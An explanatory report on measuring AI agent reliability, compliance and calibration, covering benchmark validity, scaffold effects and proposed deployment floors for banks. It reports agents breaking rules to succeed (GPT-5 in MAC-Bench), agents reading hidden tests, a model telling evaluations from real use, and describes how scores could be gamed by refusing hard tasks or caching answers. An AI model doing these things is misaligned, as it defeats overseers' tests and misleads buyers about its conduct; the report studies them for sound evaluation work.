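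The most accurate agents in the Princeton study complete about 80% of tasks, so their reliability can still vary a lot. Khanal and colleagues describe document processing as nearly saturated for the strongest models they tested. DeepSeek V3 completed 93.9% of the longer document tasks, but its pass^8 could still be anywhere from 60% to 94%. None of these studies applies the full set of Princeton tests to a benchmark on which agents score 99% or more, where the objection is strongest.

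The reply about harder benchmarks is only partly convincing. If a shop's agent handled 99.9% of ordinary returns correctly, its inconsistency on GAIA's hardest questions would hardly matter to the shop. The shop would need to measure the agent's success rate on its own tasks to know whether reliability scores had become redundant there.

A compliance score can add information even when an agent completes every task, because an agent can often complete a task while breaking a rule. GPT-5 often did this under pressure in MAC-Bench. More capable agents won't make compliance scores redundant unless the definition of success includes following the rules.

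### Which scores differ from success rates

The table gives the correlation between each score and the success rate, calculated from the figures published on Princeton's leaderboard for the 15 agents.

| Score | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| Brier-based score | 0.93 |
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.91 |
| Compliance | 0.83 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.53 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.52 |
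| Outcome consistency | 0.43 |
| Resource consistency | 0.41 |
| Harm severity | 0.28 |
| Same order of actions | 0.26 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.16 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.12 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.05 |

With only 15 agents, a correlation below about 0.51 could easily be due to chance. The agents also aren't fully independent, since they all come from three companies and some are successive versions of one model.

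The overall score ranks agents almost as their success rates do, so it adds little for someone choosing between them. Calibration adds little more, because it also depends on the success rate. An agent that stated 90% confidence on every run would score 0.27 for calibration if it succeeded on 17% of runs and 0.90 if it succeeded on 80%, even though it would be no better at predicting which runs would fail. Discrimination depends less on ability, so it is the better score for choosing an agent whose warnings are useful.

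Outcome consistency is more closely related to success rate than their correlation of 0.43 suggests. The relationship is U-shaped, because very weak and very strong agents both tend to have uniform results. Outcome consistency has a correlation of about 0.80 with $(2a-1)^2$, the lowest score possible for an agent with success rate $a$. The score is most informative for agents with success rates near 50%. Three agents with success rates between 49.9% and 52.8% scored 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73. Their success rates alone would not show this difference, though some of it may come from how their successes divide between the two benchmarks.

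A low correlation can also mean that a score contains little information. Robustness to faults barely correlates with success because the test is mild and most agents score close to 1. Robustness to paraphrase varies more between agents, so it is more likely to add information that success rates don't contain. To confirm that, someone would have to repeat the test with new paraphrases and see whether the same agents did well again.

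Compliance is closely correlated with success in the Princeton data, probably because a wrong refund lowers both scores. In MAC-Bench, where agents can succeed by breaking rules, the correlation between success and compliance across 12 models is only about 0.48. It is still positive, meaning that more successful models tended to comply slightly more, which fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' claim of a pervasive trade-off between the two.

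The trade-off does appear when the model stays the same and the framework changes. Among the four frameworks that ran GPT-4o, the higher the success rate, the lower the compliance. Four frameworks are too few to establish a rule, but the contrast supports Zhu and colleagues' argument for comparing models separately from complete systems. A company might improve on both measures by upgrading its model, but lose compliance without noticing if it changed its framework to raise success.

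Measures from the other studies vary just as widely in what they add to success rates. On very long tasks, Khanal and colleagues' partial-credit score correlates at 0.99 with the success rate, so it adds almost nothing to a ranking, though it can show where an individual run stopped. Their variance amplification factor also largely follows from success rates. In Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing game, cooperation correlated only weakly with capability, though the sample was small.

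### What the extra measurements cost

The Princeton tests take at least 12 runs per task: five ordinary runs, five with paraphrases, at least one with faults and at least one with changed formats. For the 191 tasks in the two benchmarks, that comes to about 2,300 runs per agent, compared with 191 for a single pass. If the fault and format tests also used five runs each, the total would be about 3,800. Each run must also include a question about confidence, and GPT-4o must read the trajectory twice to produce the safety scores.

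Estimating pass^k for a large k takes even more runs. Thinkingbox's 20 runs on each of 507 tasks add up to more than 10,000 runs per model, or about 180,000 for its 18 models.

The price of a run depends mainly on the model and the length of the task. Khanal and colleagues spent $4.26 on a trial of 1,368 runs and estimate that their full study of 23,392 runs cost $80 to $120, or at most about half a cent per run. They used open-weight models and capped the length of each run. Repeating METR's longest tasks with a leading commercial model would cost far more.

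Large test programmes can also introduce errors. In Khanal and colleagues' trial, three models on a free service hit their daily limits after finishing the short tasks but before starting the long ones. This inflated their success rates by up to 15%, because the missing runs were mostly on harder tasks. Two other models were listed as available but returned errors throughout. The researchers replaced all five for the full study.

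Not every user needs the whole set of tests. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability matters less when a person reviews an agent's work before it takes effect, which helps explain why coding assistants became popular despite their inconsistency. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone.

Repeated ordinary runs are the best place to start. The benchmark's existing grader can score them, and the same runs provide pass^k, outcome consistency and the variation in actions and cost. Asking for the agent's confidence adds only one model call per run and makes it possible to calculate discrimination. Testing paraphrases requires more runs and someone to check that the meaning hasn't changed. Measuring compliance requires a list of rules and often a judge. A shop whose agent can issue refunds without review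 should still measure it.

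## Whether the scores are sound measurements and predict behaviour in use

A shop that pays for a compliance score needs evidence that the score measures compliance and helps predict next month's wrong refunds. Researchers have a fair amount of evidence about the quality of the tests, but almost none about failures in real use.

### Whether a score fits its name

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, before most of the behavioural scores existed, but the newer work has similar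 gaps. For example, it still uses "coherence" for three different properties.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluators should borrow from the social sciences, which have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly. Their framework moves from a broad concept to a precise definition, then to a measuring instrument and the measurements themselves. In an earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), they observed that researchers tend to jump straight from the concept to the instrument. Khanal and colleagues did this with their meltdown detector. Had they first defined a meltdown, for example as "twenty steps without progress on any subtask", they would have seen that a threshold for varied tool calls misses an agent stuck on one tool.

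*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same property agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't simply follow some other property. Princeton's calibration score does poorly on the discriminant check because it closely follows the success rate. Convergent checks are rare for behavioural scores. For instance, nobody appears to have run the same agents through Vending-Bench and the hedge-fund drift test to see whether agents that break down in the first also lose their goal in the second.

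Another check is to compare a grader's judgements with people's. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites two such comparisons. A program that checks agents' actions in the Gaia2 benchmark had 99% precision and 95% recall against 450 human-labelled trajectories. An LLM judge did worse on 30 industrial maintenance scenarios, with agreement of 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Human raters reached 0.74 to 0.82.

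*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that graders can agree about a distorted signal, so their agreement doesn't show that a score is valid. The paper also argues that faults in different layers of an evaluation multiply. If three layers were each 90% valid and their faults were independent, the whole evaluation would be about 73% valid. The paper doesn't compute such a total for any of the five benchmark set-ups it examines.

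### Errors in the test itself

Rabanser and colleagues also tested how much faulty tasks distort behavioural scores. Of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, 24 have problems such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was clearly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. Predictability and safety also improved for almost every agent, with the largest gain in calibration. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve.

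Wrong answer keys make good agents look overconfident. Suppose an agent gets 80% of tasks right and always states 80% confidence. If the grader wrongly failed it on all 24 faulty tasks, its recorded success rate over the 50 tasks would be about 42%, and its calibration score would fall from 1 to 0.62. Its consistency score might not fall at all, even with nearly half the tasks faulty, because a wrong key fails the same correct answer on every run, and the formula counts constant failure as perfectly consistent.

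The 26 sound tasks may be easier than the others, so some of the improvement may come from the change of tasks. Correcting the 24 faulty tasks and running them again would isolate the effect of the errors.

Some faults take little effort to catch. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair broken software services, runs every task once with a known good solution, which should pass, and once with no action, which should fail. It also uses hostile agents to look for ways of gaming each task. These checks would expose a broken grader but could miss a wrong answer key, since a "good" solution written to match the key would pass.

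*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) looked for faults in recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. In some cases, the agent could read hidden tests or find the fix in a public code commit. The audit confirmed faults in 331 of 494 runs on one benchmark and 24 of 36 on another. On the other 13, the share was at most 21.7%, and on five it was zero. Some samples contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so these figures aren't rates for whole benchmarks.

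### Which part of the system earned the score

Even with sound tasks, a score describes the model, the scaffold and the test conditions together. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a slightly malformed tool call, which one scaffold may repair and another may reject. The same model output can therefore succeed or fail depending on the scaffold.

Behavioural scores depend just as much on the scaffold, as shown by how GPT-4o's compliance varied across four frameworks. A scaffold that retries failed calls makes its agent look robust, and one that deletes old messages can make an agent lose its goal. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark and acknowledge that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different reliability profiles.

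*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on 15 of τ-bench's retail tasks in each of four scaffolds. GPT-4o's success rate varied by up to 27 points between scaffolds. It tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another, and came last in a third. But 27 points is only four tasks out of 15, with one run per task, so chance could account for much of the variation.

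Variance-component analysis estimates how much each part contributes. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to about 30,000 runs from 22 benchmarks. To find how reliably a benchmark ranks models, whatever scaffold they run in, they calculate

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MI}^2}{n_i}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

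Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the lasting variation between models. The term $\sigma_{MI}^2$ is how much a model's advantage changes from task to task, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variation. The test uses $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their order, so its effect isn't in the formula.

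Suppose the first three variances are all 1 and the remainder is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 0.64. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because adding tasks doesn't shrink the scaffold term. Using eight scaffolds with the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.87.

Results on the real benchmarks are similar. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold), but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. For ranking models across varied kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

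These estimates have wide margins of error because the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard used only two or three scaffolds each. The data also record success or failure and contain few repeated runs, so the analysis can't separate an agent's erratic behaviour from a mismatch between a particular model, scaffold and task. Applying it to consistency scores would require several runs of every combination.

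*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) did a similar analysis of safety scores, using five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks. The reliability of an overall safety ranking was 0.25, but with so few models the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88. About 59% of the random variation came from models ranking differently on different benchmarks. So a model that does well on one safety test may do badly on another, which is a reason to doubt any single safety score.

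*Agent psychometrics* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate each language model's ability separately from its scaffold's. These estimates had a correlation of 0.974 with estimates from a single fixed scaffold. The correlation is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because the fixed-scaffold runs were part of the data behind both estimates and the average model had run in only about three scaffolds. Evaluators also cannot avoid the problem by questioning the model without a scaffold. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody has substantiated the assumption that a model's answers reveal how an agent built on it will act.

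### Predicting results in new conditions

Patel and colleagues want leaderboards to rank agents by how well their results carry over to conditions the benchmark didn't include. They base their case on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to answer questions about industrial equipment such as chillers and pumps. The paper combines seven earlier publications with fourteen implementation studies of the benchmark, which together produced about 6,000 judged trajectories.

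Three proposed tests depart progressively further from the original benchmark. The mildest ranks agents on some scenarios and checks whether the ranking holds on others of the same kind. A harder one ranks agents on all but one type of equipment and checks whether the ranking holds on the type left out. The hardest rewords requests, renames equipment, shifts dates and adds irrelevant details.

They also set four conditions that the results would have to meet, and promise to declare their position refuted if these fail:

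- Under at least two of the three tests, the old and new rankings have a correlation below 0.85.
- In at least 10% of random splits, the top three agents drop out of the top five.
- Agents with higher average scores also vary more in new conditions, with a correlation above 0.2.
- The top ten under the proposed ranking and the top ten by average score have an overlap below 0.85.

The last condition is very easy to meet. Overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share nine agents, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, so replacing one agent is enough to meet the condition.

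Noise alone could satisfy the first condition. If two tests measure the same ability but each has a reliability of 0.8, their scores will correlate at only about 0.8. That result would support Patel and colleagues' position even though the true ranking was the same in both. Repeating runs in both settings and correcting for noise would fix this.

The main evidence on rankings comes from a competition with 149 teams. On its planning track, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams, with a confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.87. On the execution track it was −0.13 across 13 teams, with an interval of −0.64 to 0.45. The execution interval is too wide to show whether the public ranking predicted the hidden one at all, but it suggests a correlation well below 0.85. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores among them, and the resulting ties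 also make the rankings less stable.

The fourteen studies mostly show that performance depends on the conditions. In one, the pass rate was 84.1% on scenarios about bearings and 42.7% on scenarios about motors. In another, with 2,420 trajectories, changing how the agent planned and checked its work raised the pass rate from 43.2% to 55.5%. These results don't show whether rankings carry over, since every agent could do worse on motors and still keep its rank. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the studies are unpublished and that they ran no new experiments.

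They also sketch a score for each agent:

$$PV=\alpha\,\bar Y-\beta\,\sigma_{\text{rank}}-\gamma\,\text{IQR}$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the agent's average score, $\sigma_{\text{rank}}$ is how much its rank moves between new conditions, and IQR is the spread of the middle half of its scenario scores. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ would be chosen so that the score best matches rankings in the new conditions. But the score already uses the agent's ranks in those conditions, so matching them would prove little. Rath's stability index was circular in a similar way. A fair test would need further conditions not used to calculate the score or choose its weights.

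### Predicting failures in real use

No published study appears to have tested whether a stability, drift or fairness score predicts incidents or failures after deployment. Patel and colleagues have no data linking their rankings to outcomes such as how often operators override an agent. Rabanser and colleagues cite real incidents involving Replit's assistant and OpenAI's Operator as a reason for their work, but neither is among the 15 agents they scored. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) list as an open research question which measures best predict real incidents.

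The closest evidence concerns success rates. According to *DEMM-Bench* (2026), David Rein had software maintainers review 296 AI-written code changes. The share they would have accepted was about 24 percentage points lower than the automated SWE-bench score. If a success rate can overstate acceptable work by that much, it isn't safe to assume that an untested behavioural score predicts behaviour in real use.

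Public incident reports can't show how often agents fail in use, because they seldom include how much an agent was used. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) therefore use such reports to classify causes but not to calculate failure rates. Suppose one shop's agent issues three wrong refunds in 1,000 conversations and another's issues five in 50,000. The first has fewer incidents, but its failure rate is 30 times as high.

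A proper study would score many agents before release, log every conversation and serious failure, and check whether the behavioural scores improved predictions of serious failures based on success rates alone. It would need a lot of data. If one agent fails seriously once per 1,000 conversations and another fails twice, 10,000 conversations with each would produce about 10 and 20 failures, and that difference could still be due to chance.

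Companies may already have some of these data. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies evaluated their agents without a benchmark, relying instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. A company that also ran the behavioural tests could compare the scores with its own records.

### How weights change the winner

Without data on failures, there is little basis for deciding how much each property should count in an overall score. Suppose two agents have these scores:

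| Agent | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall, equal weights | Overall, consistency counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.817 | 0.825 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.827 | 0.795 |

B scores higher with equal weights, but A scores higher once consistency has more than 1.2 times the weight of predictability. A shop whose agent issues refunds unsupervised might prefer A, while one with staff ready to check doubtful cases might prefer B for its warnings.

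Equal weights also don't necessarily give components equal influence on the ranking. A component on which every agent scores about the same barely affects the ranking, whatever its weight. Princeton's mild fault test is nearly such a component.

Rabanser and colleagues describe their choices as subjective and advise users to look at the individual metrics. If an overall ranking is unavoidable, its publisher could show which agents keep the same rank under a range of sensible weights. An agent that scores higher than another on every component will rank above it under any weights.

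### When a score becomes a target

A developer can raise several behavioural scores at once by making an agent refuse hard tasks. For example, an agent might always succeed on five tasks and have an even chance on five harder ones, where it also breaks a rule in one run out of five. It states its chances of success honestly. The table shows what happens to its scores over many runs if it starts refusing the hard tasks and states zero confidence in them.

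| Score | Attempts every task | Refuses the hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 75% | 50% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Compliance rate | 90% | 100% |
| Brier-based score | 0.875 | 1.00 |

Every behavioural score in the table becomes perfect while the agent does a third less work. This may be worthwhile if a person takes over the refused tasks, as Mei's shop could arrange for its harder returns. A buyer can judge that only if the evaluator also reports the success rate and the share of tasks the agent attempted.

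More subtly, a developer could raise an agent's consistency score by having its scaffold store answers and reuse them for repeated questions, or could train the model on a benchmark's published paraphrases. Rabanser and colleagues warn that improving the scores without fixing the underlying failures would create a false sense of security. Nobody seems to have documented a developer gaming a consistency or fairness score, perhaps because few buyers use these scores to choose agents yet.

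A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. *Incident-Arena* cites an earlier finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell evaluations from real use with an AUROC of 0.83. The benchmark therefore keeps hints of a test out of its instructions, creates new faults and blocks websites where the agent might find the answers.

### Setting minimum levels for deployment

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work. Hsu and colleagues develop this idea for banks in a working draft dated September 2026. Several of them work with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. They note that the guidance on model risk that American regulators issued in April 2026 leaves out AI agents.

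Under their proposal, each deployed agent would have a profile stating how independently it works, in what setting, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. The profile covers only one combination of model, scaffold, tools and access rights. Changing any of these can invalidate the profile, because the old test results may no longer apply. Pan and colleagues also treat evidence as expiring when the system changes.

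The profile reports success, consistency, robustness, rule compliance and other measures separately. The bank sets minimum levels (floors) before testing. Failing a safety floor blocks the profile, however good the average is. In one example, an agent reviews alerts about possible money laundering and recommends what to do. It must never try to close a case or contact a customer, and it must never invent a fact in its report. The profile is valid for a month at most.

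Profiles also state who produced the evidence. At the lowest level, the bank only describes its agent. At the next level, the bank runs its own tests, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs them. If parts of the claim have different levels of evidence, the profile's headline level is the lowest of them, so a well-tested part can't make up for an untested one.

Hsu and colleagues would also test the human checks. If staff are supposed to approve each action, the bank would occasionally insert a wrong but harmless proposal and see whether anyone caught it. If staff approve an agent's proposals without checking them, the agent would count as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

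The proposal avoids arbitrary weights, but someone still has to choose the floors, and the draft's examples leave most of the numerical ones blank. Hsu and colleagues haven't yet tested whether profiles reduce failures, and they list the number of test runs needed as another open question. That number matters a lot for a floor such as "no prohibited action during testing". An agent that attempts a prohibited action in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of passing 20 independent runs, but a 5% chance of passing 300.
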